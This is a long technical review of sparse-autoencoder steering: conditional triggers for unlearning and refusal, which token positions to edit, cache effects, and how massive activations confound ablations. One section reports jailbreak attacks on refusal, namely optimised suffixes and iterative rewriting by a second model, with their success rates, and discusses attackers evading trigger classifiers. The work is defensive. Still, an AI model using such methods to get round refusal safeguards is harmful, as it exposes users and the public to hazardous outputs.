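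The stated reason for that threshold is also puzzling. According to the paper, at most 19% of the latents ever reached zero over the whole dataset, but in a sparse code, nearly every latent should be zero at nearly every token. The measurement may have used encoder scores from before the SAE's own threshold, or totals over whole texts. If the trigger used the same values, "active" means something different here than in other papers.

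Refusal Clamp seems more likely to disrupt the model than to teach it to refuse. Pushing a refusal latent far below zero should make refusals less likely, if it has any specific effect, and −500 may be enough to disrupt the model along almost any direction. Consistent with this, the edited model kept producing gibberish when the researchers searched for a suffix that would make it give a hazardous answer. As in the random-latent test on gemma-2b-it, the biology latents may have served mainly to trigger the disruption.

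*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) presents Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a method that determines whether to apply the edit for the whole input rather than for each token.

1. Choose latents with a high average squared activation on hazardous texts compared with ordinary ones.
2. For each input, compute the share of tokens at which at least one of the chosen latents is active.
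3. Flag the input if this share exceeds a threshold, usually set so that 95% of ordinary texts fall below it.
4. In a flagged input, clamp every chosen latent to −c at every token. Leave other inputs alone.

With this method, a single stray activation no longer triggers an edit, as it did in the earlier method. But once an input is flagged, the clamp also acts at tokens where the latents are inactive.

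Muhamed and colleagues tested the guardrail on gemma-2-2b-it, using 522 hazardous biology questions that the model originally answered correctly regardless of the order of the options. For each method, they picked the setting that most reduced the number of correct biology answers while keeping at least 99% of the correct answers to general questions. The guardrail left 29.6% of the biology answers correct, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the method of Farrell and colleagues.

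They then kept their own latents but replaced the sequence trigger with the older token-level one. Clamps stronger than −100 still removed the hazardous answers, but accuracy on the general questions fell, whereas it had stayed above 99% with the sequence trigger. The better choice of latents also lowered hazardous accuracy, by 8% on average at equal strength under the token-level trigger. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the trigger, because the sequence version also edits tokens where the latents are inactive.

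The trigger probably accounts for most of the result. If the edited model guesses on flagged questions, it gets 25% of them right, so an overall accuracy of 29.6% implies that the trigger fired on about 94% of the biology questions. In that case, a program that picked a random answer whenever the trigger fired would score the same. Results also changed little for clamps between −100 and −500, which makes sense if −100 already disables the model on flagged questions.

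Muhamed and colleagues also state a theorem that if this share tends to be higher on hazardous texts, a threshold on it catches the most hazardous texts possible for a given rate of false alarms. That condition is too weak to guarantee this. Suppose the share is low on 80% of ordinary texts, middling on 10% and high on 10%, while the corresponding figures for hazardous texts are 40%, 49% and 11%. Flagging only high shares catches 11% of hazardous texts, with false alarms on 10% of ordinary ones. Flagging only middling shares catches 49% with the same rate of false alarms. A threshold worked in their data because the two kinds of question separated well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

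### Comparing with a prompt that is always there

Conditional edits have an advantage over most baselines, whether or not they use an SAE. Interpretability researchers discussed this online in connection with Benchify, a company that used a language model to write software tests. The model kept using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, which often made the tests unreliable. Changing the prompt hadn't fixed this and tended to make the model ignore other instructions. An SAE edit that acted only when a regular-expression latent was active solved the problem with fewer side effects.

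One researcher was surprised that editing activations gave finer control than prompting. Another replied that this was to be expected, because a prompt is present on every input, whereas the edit does nothing when the latent is inactive. How well this works depends on how good a classifier the encoder is. On this view, zeroing a latent is always conditional, and even more so because the size of the edit also depends on the activation. Zeroing a latent or removing a direction should therefore do little damage where the concept is absent, while constant steering probably always has side effects.

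O'Brien and colleagues' results support this view. When both the clamp and the system prompt were always on, clamping to 10 lowered the MMLU score by 10.2 points and the prompt lowered it by 0.8. The clamp also prevented far more unsafe answers, so the two weren't compared at the same level of safety. But the results give no evidence that always-on SAE edits do less damage to capabilities than prompts.

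In a fair comparison, the baseline has the same trigger as the SAE edit. For Benchify, one proposal was to check the output every 100 tokens or so and, if a regular expression had appeared, go back and insert a comment telling the model not to use one. The team behind the SAE edit objected that regenerating text takes a lot of compute and that the comment is hard to place usefully. They had also found that repeating the instruction just before generation didn't help.

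An even simpler baseline is to discard any output that breaks the rule and try again. If the model breaks one rule 10% of the time, this takes 1.11 attempts on average. With 20 such rules, broken independently, it takes 8.2 attempts. Steering that cut each failure rate to 1% would reduce this to 1.2. The team had not considered this baseline, which would probably have been hard to beat for a single rule.

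The same reasoning applies to unlearning. RMU changes the model's weights, so it affects every input, and neither of the two later papers restricted it to flagged inputs in the main comparison. A fairer test would send flagged inputs to the RMU model and all others to the original. RMU could then use much stronger settings without harming general answers, and it might no longer do worse than the guardrail.

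For refusal, the obvious baseline is to return a fixed refusal message whenever the classifier fires. This would refuse at least as many unsafe prompts as the conditional clamp, because the clamped model doesn't refuse everything the classifier flags. The clamp can only do better on safe prompts flagged by mistake, which the model may still answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest reserving steering for borderline prompts where the classifier is uncertain, and the clamp could help there.

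### Missed firings and false ones

The trigger can fail to fire when it should, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged, or it can fire on text that should have been left alone, which then receives the full edit. Raising the threshold reduces false triggers but causes more misses. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, setting it above the 95th percentile of ordinary texts let more hazardous questions through, and setting it below the 90th did more damage to general answers.

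Token-level triggers are prone to false firings in long texts because they are checked at every token. If ten latents each fire wrongly on one token in 10,000, independently of each other, at least one of them fires wrongly on about one token in 1,000. A text of 500 tokens then has a 39% chance of at least one unwanted edit. A single unwanted edit can also affect the rest of the text.

Averaging over the whole input protects against this but makes it easier to miss a short passage. If the latents are active on 30 tokens of a 50-token question, the share of active tokens is 60%. Adding 950 harmless tokens before the question lowers the share to 3%, which may be below the threshold, though a token-level trigger would still catch the question.

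An attacker may also try to evade the trigger. O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers can fool prompt classifiers, so steering that depends on one can be evaded too, whereas a constant edit has no trigger to evade. They tested a constant edit against computer-optimised suffixes that make a model begin its answer to a harmful request by agreeing. These suffixes may work by suppressing the refusal latents, in which case an edit applied only where those latents are active would fail during the attack. Clamping two refusal latents to 6 at all times cut the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 3.3%, but lowered the model's MMLU score by about seven points.

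However, the suffixes had been optimised against the model without steering, not against the steered model. Another attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request after each failure, was harder to stop. Clamping latent 22373 to 6 lowered its success rate only from 91.4% to 82.0%. Clamping to 12 lowered it to 10.0% but also halved the model's MMLU score.

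## At which token positions should the edit be made?

An edit without a trigger needs a list of token positions. Suppose the made-up model reads its ten-token prompt and writes an answer of 100 tokens. The program runs the model at 109 positions, since it never feeds the last generated token back in. These are the common choices:

| Scheme | Positions edited | Number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 1–109 | 109 |
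| All prompt tokens | 1–10 | 10 |
| Last prompt token | 10 | 1 |
| Generated tokens only | 11–109 | 99 |
| One chosen token | for example 4 | 1 |

Studies that edit the whole prompt often skip its first token. The number of edits predicts their effect poorly, because an edit at one position also changes what the model computes at later positions.

### How an edit reaches later tokens

A language model handles the prompt and the answer in two phases, as *Moment-KV* (2026) describes. During prefill, it processes all the prompt tokens in a single forward pass. During decoding, it processes one new token at a time.

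Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each layer it computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between a later token's query and an earlier token's key determines how strongly the later token attends to the earlier one, and the earlier token's value is the information that the later token receives. The program stores all keys and values in a cache, so a new token can attend to all the earlier text without the model processing that text again.

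Suppose a researcher adds a decoder direction at token 4, at the output of layer 15 in a model with 32 layers.

1. The model has already computed token 4's keys and values in layers 1 to 15, so those stay the same.
2. Layer 16 computes a new key and value from the edited vector. The key changes how much attention later tokens pay to token 4, and the value changes what they get from it.
3. Tokens 5 to 10 attend to token 4 in layer 16, so their vectors change as well. From layer 17 on, their own keys and values pass the change along.
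4. The program stores all these keys and values in the cache.
5. Every generated token attends to the cache, and so reads the altered keys and values in layers 16 to 32.

A prompt edit therefore affects the whole answer, even though the program makes it only once. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) uses this by adding steering vectors directly to the stored values when it builds the cache, so steering then takes no further computation. It does not change the keys, because the model encodes a token's position by rotating its key, and adding vectors to rotated keys damages them.

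An edit at generated tokens doesn't change the prompt's stored keys and values, so the model's representation of the question stays intact. The edited tokens may still attend to the question differently.

The edit also affects later tokens through the text the model generates. If the edit makes the model write "Istanbul", that word becomes part of the context and influences the rest of the answer, even if the program then restores every altered key and value.

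Caching can also change which tokens a line of code edits. With a cache, a program that edits "the last position" in each forward pass edits the last prompt token and then each generated token, and the altered keys and values stay in the cache. Without a cache, the program reprocesses the whole text at every step and edits only the newest token, so the earlier edits are lost. Code that edits "the first position" edits only the opening token during prefill, but during decoding with a cache it edits every generated token, because each one arrives as a sequence of length one.

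Some software, including vLLM and SGLang, also reuses cached keys and values between prompts that begin the same way. Unless the researcher switches this off or separates the caches, an unsteered baseline run could use keys and values that were changed by an edit in an earlier run.

### The last prompt token belongs to both phases

The vector at the last prompt token produces the first token of the answer, so editing "generated tokens only" is ambiguous. If the edit starts at the first generated token, the unedited model has already chosen that token.

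*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) describes its edits as applying only during generation, but its formula starts them at the last prompt token. The difference matters most for multiple-choice questions that the model answers with one letter. An edit that starts at the first generated token comes too late to change that letter, so under the formula only the edit at the last prompt token can affect the answer.

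Cho and colleagues treat MMLU as a single-token task. Their method raised Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score from 52.2% to 55.5%. This gain must come from edits at a single token position, so it isn't evidence about steering throughout a long answer.

Prompts for chat models usually end with formatting that opens the model's turn, so the last prompt token is not the last word of the user's question. A program that finds the edit position before adding this formatting will edit a different token from the one intended.

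### How much strength does each scheme tolerate?

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four schemes for choosing token positions on two small chat models. They added vectors for various concepts while the models answered ordinary questions in up to 32 tokens. Another language model labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted. For each scheme, they looked for the smallest multiple of the vector at which most answers started to break down, and used it as the upper limit in their experiments.

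| Positions edited | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |

Before the output breaks down, an edit at the last prompt token can thus be about 17 to 27 times as strong as an edit at every token. These ratios are rough because the limits are round numbers, and the study gives only one limit per scheme for each model even though it steered at two layers.

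The number of edited positions doesn't explain the pattern. Editing the output tokens changes up to about 30 positions, but it has the same limit as editing one prompt token. Editing the whole prompt has a far lower limit than either, although questions of this kind are short. (In a similar test by Bao and colleagues, prompts averaged 13 to 21 tokens, depending on the model.)

A likely reason is that editing the whole prompt leaves no clean copy of the question. Editing only the last prompt token or only the output tokens leaves the other tokens intact. If the whole-prompt edit included the opening token, that may have lowered its limit further. It is still surprising that output tokens can be edited so strongly, since these edits directly affect every word the model writes.

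Gao and colleagues used difference-of-means vectors, not SAE latents. Each vector is the average difference between activations for texts with and without the concept, so a factor of 1 means a change the size of that average difference. An SAE decoder direction has length one, so the factors 3 and 50 can't be used as strengths for SAE latents.

The mechanism should carry over to SAE edits, because the later layers turn h + αd into keys and values in the same way regardless of where d comes from. Moving an SAE edit from every token to one token should therefore require a new strength, probably a much higher one. A fair comparison of position schemes first has to choose comparable strengths for them, because using the same strength for all of them mainly shows which scheme that strength suits.

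### Steering while the model writes

Cho and colleagues ran one of the larger tests of SAE edits during generation. They choose the latents whose activations on generated tokens correlate best with correct answers. They then add each chosen latent's decoder direction, multiplied by the latent's average activation on correct answers. The results below are for Gemma 2 2B with one latent from each layer. The HarmBench score is the share of the benchmark's harmful requests that the model refuses.

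| Benchmark | Unsteered | Steered (mean ± standard deviation over runs) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2% | 55.5% ± 0.6 |
| HarmBench | 46.6% | 73.8% ± 8.8 |
| GSM8K | 54.4% | 40.3% ± 24.4 |

The GSM8K result comes from three runs, and its mean and standard deviation are consistent with two runs staying near the baseline and one collapsing to about 12%. Cho and colleagues suggest that multi-step problems need different steering at different steps, which a constant edit cannot provide. The refusal gain also came with more refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 2.4% to 21.9% in a test with one random seed.

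These results show that edits during generation can work, but the study did not steer the same latents at other positions, so it does not show that they work better than edits elsewhere. The "all tokens" condition in one of its comparisons refers to the tokens used to choose the latents, not the tokens at which they were edited.

Editing a single position can still sharply reduce accuracy. When Cho and colleagues steered with randomly chosen latents, changing only the last prompt token in each layer, the MMLU score fell to 6.3%, far below chance.

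### Strength that fades

The fading edit in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, meant to prevent repetitive text, has this strength at generation step t, starting from t = 0:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strengths of the first five steps are about 400, 119, 50, 26 and 15. The first two steps receive at least 80% of the total strength however long the answer is, so the schedule is close to an edit at two positions.

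The paper tested it on mathematics problems with base versions of Gemma 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The table shows results for the 9B model. An answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output.

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.4% | 64.7% |
| Fading SAE edit | 52.2% | 70.8% |
| Appending the word "to" to the prompt | 51.6% | 68.3% |
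| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 69.7% | 80.6% |

The best decay exponent was k = 3 for GSM8K and k = 4 for SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. Slower decay (k = 1 or 2) gave worse results.

The SAE edit had little more effect than appending a single word. On the 2B model, the closest match was "Since", which gave 18.4% on GSM8K, compared with 18.9% for the steered latent. This suggests that the edit mainly makes the model begin with a word that leads into an explanation. It also suggests that constant steering produced "Since Since Since..." because the edit that makes "Since" likely as the first word also makes it likely as the next one.

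It is less clear how much of the edit stays in the cache, because the formula gives a strength for each step but doesn't specify positions, and the experiments generated one token per call. If each call reprocessed the whole text at the current strength, the strong early edits were gone by the next call and could have affected later tokens only through the words the model had already written.

### Steering random tokens

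Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested whether steering has to act at every generated token. They combined the decoder directions of ten SAE latents into one vector and added it at each token with probability p. They also tried editing only the first 32 or 64 tokens, this time drawing once per text, with probability p, to decide whether to edit that text.

On Llama 3.1 8B, randomly editing tokens with p = 0.5 achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from editing every token. Making the text express fear or sadness took more edits, and p = 0.7 gave over 75% of the full effect. For Gemma 2 2B, the study reports the share of generated tokens it actually edited. The last two columns give the average fall in toxicity and the average rise in fear, measured by automatic classifiers.

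| Edit | Tokens edited | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, p = 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random tokens, p = 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random tokens, p = 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32 tokens, p = 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 tokens, p = 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

For toxicity, editing half the tokens gives about 90% of the effect of editing nearly all of them. For fear, it gives only 43%.

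Random edits work so well partly because an unedited token can still attend, through the cache, to the edited tokens before it. If each generated token is edited with probability p = 0.5, the chance that none of the previous ten was edited is less than one in a thousand.

Eshraghi and colleagues report that random editing has a larger effect than window editing at the same p. This comparison disadvantages window editing, which leaves half of the texts unedited at p = 0.5. We can estimate the effect on an edited text by dividing the average effect by p. By this estimate, editing the first 32 tokens at p = 0.9 lowers toxicity by about 0.256, almost as much as editing 87% of all tokens at random. Extending the window to 64 tokens adds almost nothing to the effect on toxicity but nearly doubles the effect on fear.

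So an edit at the start of the answer is enough for one of these behaviours but not the other. Perhaps a continuation that starts out civil tends to stay civil, whereas a neutral text needs repeated pushes to keep sounding afraid. (The method section describes the window as part of the prompt, but the reported shares of edited tokens fit a window at the start of the generated text.)

Editing fewer tokens also damaged the text less. Repetition and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a separate language model) both increased with the share of tokens edited. Eshraghi and colleagues chose the edit strength with every token edited, then used it for most comparisons. In a separate test, the best strength rose as they edited fewer tokens, so the main results may underestimate how effective sparse edits can be.

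The runs also rescaled the edited vector to its original length, limited its component along the steering direction and penalised repeated words. In one test, these three safeguards together reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30. The results of these runs may not hold for a plain decoder addition, which has none of the safeguards.

### When are a few positions enough?

An instruction in a prompt occupies fixed token positions but still influences a long answer. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask whether an edit at an existing token could have the same effect as adding a token to the prompt.

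For one attention head, editing the last prompt token can provably have the same effect as adding an instruction token, under certain conditions. The head's output is a weighted average of values. Suppose the last prompt token has weight 2 before normalisation, and an added instruction token would have weight 6. A single edited token can replace both if its weight is 8 and its value is one quarter the original token's value plus three quarters the instruction token's. The edit therefore has to change both the key and the value by the right amounts, which is possible if some direction changes the attention the token receives without changing its value.

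The proof shows that a one-token edit can act like an instruction, but it covers one head at one layer, with the rest of the context held fixed. The required vector depends on the prompt and on the token that attends to the edited one. For other attending tokens, the match may only be approximate, and in Zhu and Zhu's measurements it tended to get worse as they edited more tokens. An SAE latent's decoder direction is fixed in advance, so it is not guaranteed to change the key and the value in the proportion needed to act like an instruction.

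In their behavioural experiments, Zhu and Zhu edited only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, and then let the model continue unedited. They used ordinary difference-of-means directions instead of specially constructed ones. The experiments covered four open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment, controlling politeness and following two instructions about answer format.

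The short edits often kept much of the control of steering throughout, while reducing accuracy on other questions less. Editing five tokens generally gave more control than editing one, but reduced accuracy more. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also compared the short edits with steering that faded linearly or exponentially, and with methods that adapt the strength to the activation. Some of these alternatives gave more control in several settings, but none was consistently better on both control and accuracy.

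One edit could plausibly cause a refusal. In one example, the edit makes the model begin with "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal follows. The formatting tasks are more surprising because the edit still affects how the model writes the final answer after it has worked through a mathematics problem.

Zhu and Zhu do not establish whether the altered key-value cache or the generated text sustains the effect that far. A researcher could test this by letting the edited model write 20 tokens, then processing the prompt and those tokens again without the edit and letting the model continue. The behaviour would continue if the text were enough to sustain it and stop if the altered cache were needed.

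### Vectors trained for the prompt

Bao and colleagues trained separate steering vectors for different sets of positions. They say prompt-only vectors work mainly by changing the cached keys and values. The table shows their best AxBench scores on Gemma 2 9B for ten concepts. The concept score is the grade for including the concept.

| Tokens edited | Overall score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
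| Whole prompt and answer | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| Whole prompt | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 0.92 | 1.14 |

Editing the whole prompt made the concept appear most strongly in the answers but gave the lowest overall score. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that models tolerate only weak edits to the whole prompt. Editing two tokens at each end gave the best overall score, as it did on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B. However, its lead over editing the whole text is small given that the test used only ten concepts.

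The difference in lost ability is much larger. On a condensed version of GSM8K, unsteered Gemma 2 9B answered 93.0% of questions correctly. Applying a steering vector to the whole text reduced accuracy to 8.6%, while applying it to four prompt tokens reduced accuracy to 68.4%. Even the four-token edit reduced accuracy far more than asking the model to include the concept, which left it at 88.6%.

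Editing only four tokens may have too little influence in a long prompt. On GSM8K prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the four-token edit got a lower overall steering score than the full edit on Gemma 2 9B (0.49 against 0.64) but a higher one on the larger Qwen model (1.04 against 0.75). The result on Gemma may be weaker because later tokens that attend only weakly to the edited tokens receive little of the change. Bao and colleagues attribute the better result on Qwen to the larger model's ability to bring in the concept while still writing well.

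The two studies differ on whether vectors made for the whole text can be reused at fewer positions. According to Bao and colleagues, they cannot be reused as they are on a few prompt tokens, because the best directions differ and the strength has to be chosen again. Zhu and Zhu got good results with existing directions, but they chose a new strength for each span. Changing only the strength may therefore be enough for some behaviours, even if a vector trained for those positions would do better.

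An early SAE experiment supports this. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda steered GPT-2 XL towards angry continuations of "I think you're" by adding one anger latent's decoder direction only at the token "think". The continuations still seemed coherent at the most effective strength, 820, which was just over 30 times the latent's activation on the word "Anger". The edit gave a better trade-off between angry words and damage to the model than an existing anger vector of which this latent was only one component. The prompt was five tokens long, including the beginning-of-sequence token, so the model had few other tokens to attend to.

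These experiments suggest trying a short edit first if the prompt is short and the opening of the answer largely settles the behaviour. Continued editing is more likely to help if the text has to keep expressing something, as in the fear experiment. It may also help when the prompt works against the edit. When Bao and colleagues added instructions to avoid the concept, vectors applied to the whole text at full strength resisted them best.

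### Testing a latent where it is active

A steering edit can go at any position that later tokens will attend to, even if the latent is not naturally active there. In the ten-token prompt, adding the Turkish latent's direction at token 10 may well make the answer mention Turkey, although the latent is active only at token 4. That effect is weak evidence of what the latent does at token 4.

To test a latent's normal role, a researcher has to edit it at positions where it is active. If a latent is active only at token 4, zeroing it at token 10 changes nothing, so the unchanged output is not evidence that the latent is unimportant. Zeroing it at every position avoids this mistake and still changes its value only at token 4.

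If a latent is active at several tokens, zeroing it at one token at a time can show which occurrence matters. Conmy and Nanda took apart a steering vector for weddings, built from the sentence "I talk about weddings constantly". They traced most of its effect to particular latents at the last three positions, which averaging over positions would have hidden.

Editing a latent at the token where a concept originates can miss the concept if attention has already copied the information to another token. Suppose attention in layer 10 copies "this is about Turkey" from token 4 to token 10, and the SAE is at layer 15. Zeroing the latent at token 4 leaves the copy at token 10 in place, perhaps in a different latent. The output may hardly change, even though the model relies on the concept. Repeating the test with an SAE from before layer 10 can reveal this problem.

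Where to edit also depends on which output the researcher measures. Only edits in the prompt can affect the probability of the first answer token. If the researcher measures the content of a whole answer, the latent may become active again on tokens the model generates. Zeroing the latent only in the prompt then tests how the model uses the concept when processing the question, while zeroing it throughout also tests how the model uses the concept when generating the answer.

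## Why do many studies leave the first token unedited?

In most language models, the vector at the first token is much longer than the others, and later tokens attend to it heavily. Editing it can damage the model's output for reasons unrelated to the latent's concept. Guo and colleagues zero latents at every position except the first, and the training data for several large SAE releases excludes that position.

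### Massive activations and attention sinks

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for extreme values in the residual stream. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, the median magnitude was 0.2 and the largest was about 2,600. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values at that layer, and at most four are massive. These are always in the same two coordinates, at the opening token and at the first full stop or line break.

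Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs these massive values by setting them to zero. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69.0% to 36.8%, while zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Setting the massive values to their averages instead left accuracy at 68.9%. The model therefore needs these values to be present, but their small variations between texts don't matter.

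Many studies probably leave the first token unedited because editing it can disrupt attention. In each attention head, a token's weights over itself and the earlier tokens add up to one, so the head must assign weight even when no token is relevant. Much of that weight goes to attention sinks, which are tokens with massive activations, such as the first. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so attending to it adds little. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks prevent information from different tokens from mixing too much. If an edit destroys the sink, that attention moves to other tokens, and all later tokens take in more information from them than usual.

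In some models, almost any token becomes a sink if it comes first. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that 99.65% of Llama 2 7B's vocabulary triggers massive activations when placed first. Other models need the BOS token to form a sink there. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, a model trained with BOS always in front loses its sink when BOS is missing, while a model trained without BOS forms a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first.

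The first token can attend only to itself, so a BOS token has the same vector in every prompt. A latent active there cannot be responding to the prompt's content, so a test of how the model uses that content can skip the position without affecting the result. Skipping it can matter for steering, because an edit there can affect every later token. *BOS Summary* (2026) uses this effect in models that process images and text, by changing only what the BOS position attends to.

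The layer being edited also matters. Massive activations appear suddenly, at layer 2 in Llama 2 7B, and last until near the final layer, so SAEs on middle layers receive them at full size. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward layer. They form when this coordinate passes a certain value, so an edit before that layer could prevent them if it moves the coordinate far enough.

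### SAEs that never saw the first token

SAEs are trained to reduce squared error, which a few enormous vectors can dominate. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's release for Gemma 2, excludes BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from training. *Llama Scope* (2024) excludes the corresponding start and end tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) does the same in a smaller experiment. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) largely keeps the original Gemma Scope training method and also leaves these tokens out of its quality scores. *Qwen-Scope* instead removes activations with extremely large norms, but does not give the cutoff.

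Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested such filtering by training SAEs without any activation longer than ten times the median, then evaluating them on all tokens. On GPT-2, the squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. Running the model on these reconstructions gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an SAE trained on all activations. On ordinary tokens, the two SAEs were equally accurate.

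An SAE can reconstruct later tokens well but fail badly at the first. Restoring the error term keeps the bad reconstruction from affecting the model, but the encoder still computes the first token's latent activations from an input unlike its training data.

### One direction, rebuilt by many latents

Including the massive tokens in training causes a different problem. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models with different random seeds, allowing up to 64 active latents per token. They also found that the first principal component, the direction along which a model's activations vary most, accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B and 99.9% in Qwen2.5 7B.

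A few tokens can produce such figures because variance depends on squared lengths. If one token in 100 has length 1,000 in a fixed direction and the others have length 15 in varied directions, the fixed direction accounts for about 98% of the variance.

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If w is the dominant direction's share and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

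unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w).

For Qwen, that is 0.037% divided by 0.112%.

The latents that reconstruct the dominant direction are also hard to interpret, because many sparse combinations of latents can produce the same vector. Suppose a token's component along the dominant direction v is 1,000. One latent with decoder direction v could produce it with an activation of 1,000. So could two latents with decoder directions 0.2v + 0.98u and 0.2v − 0.98u, where u is any direction perpendicular to v, if each had an activation of 2,500. Each would contribute 500 along v, and their contributions along u, about +2,450 and −2,450, would cancel.

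Both descriptions are exact, and the training objective limits only the number of active latents, so it doesn't favour either. Since u can be almost anything, each training run can end up with different latents. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles and found 38 to 106 of them per model.

Zeroing one of the two latents removes 500 along v and leaves 2,450 along u uncancelled. The resulting error is about two and a half times as long as the original vector. Zeroing both removes 1,000 along v and leaves nothing along u. A large effect from zeroing one such latent may therefore come from the broken cancellation rather than from what the latent represents.

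To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-ranked latent's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5 7B, but 71% in Llama 3.1 8B, so the explanation is less complete for that model.

This strongly affects which latents rank highest by ablation effect. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart with a similar decoder direction in another training run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 latents chosen at random. A researcher who picks latents by ablation effect in such a model is therefore mostly studying latents that depend on the random seed.

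Keeping the error term doesn't solve this, because zeroing a latent still changes the activation by −zd. Replacing the latent with its mean doesn't solve it either, and left even fewer of GPT-2's top 50 latents matched than zeroing did. The two edits are nearly the same for latents active only at rare tokens.

Training the SAE with a penalty on the sum of its latent activations does help. In the example, the two tilted latents have a total activation of 5,000 and the aligned one has 1,000, so the penalty favours the aligned latent. In SAEs of this type, 95–100% of the top 50 latents had a match in every model tested.

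### When skipping the first position works

If massive activations occur only at the first position, leaving it out removes the dominant direction from the data. Delisle and Tan measured that direction's share of the variance with different tokens excluded, recomputing the direction each time:

| Model | All tokens | First position excluded | Special tokens also excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
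| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Skipping the first position reduces the share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only if the text starts with BOS. It barely reduces the share in Qwen2.5 7B, where it leaves 99.7%, or in Pythia-1.4B, so later tokens in these models must also carry massive activations. Sun and colleagues found such activations on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of" in several other models.

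Excluding position zero did not change the Gemma result at all, with texts of up to 512 tokens. The program may have padded short texts on the left, so that position zero held padding and BOS came later. Code that skips position zero should check that BOS is there.

Llama and Qwen show the same contrast when their activations are edited during a forward pass. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's component along the dominant direction with its overall average, Llama's loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. Using a separate average for each position brought Llama's loss back to 2.60, but Qwen's only down to 4.44. A rule based on fixed positions cannot handle massive activations whose positions vary from text to text.

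A rule based on length can exclude tokens with unusually large activations. For Qwen3 8B, Delisle and Tan excluded activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At the early and middle layers they tested, all three cutoffs removed the same tokens, about 0.8% of the total, and the dominant direction's share fell from over 99% to about 3%. At a late layer, the highest cutoff removed nothing, so the threshold needs to be checked for each layer.

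### Removing the direction or filtering the latents

Delisle and Tan propose two remedies that keep every token. The first, which they call bypass, changes how the SAE is trained:

1. Subtract the average activation and compute the dominant direction v.
2. Remove each activation's component along v.
3. Train the SAE on what remains.
4. Add the removed component and the average back to the SAE's output.

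The language model still receives the signal its attention sinks depend on, but the latents no longer have to reconstruct it. In the models where top-ranked latents had been unusually hard to reproduce, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside the dominant direction also improved, by a third in Qwen2.5 7B and by less than 5% in the other models.

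For an existing SAE, the simpler remedy is to exclude from the ranking any latent whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with v. This removes only 0.7–3.9% of the latents in use and raises the matched share of the top 50 to 77.5–96%. In GPT-2, the average effect on loss of zeroing a top-50 latent fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the original effect had come from tiles.

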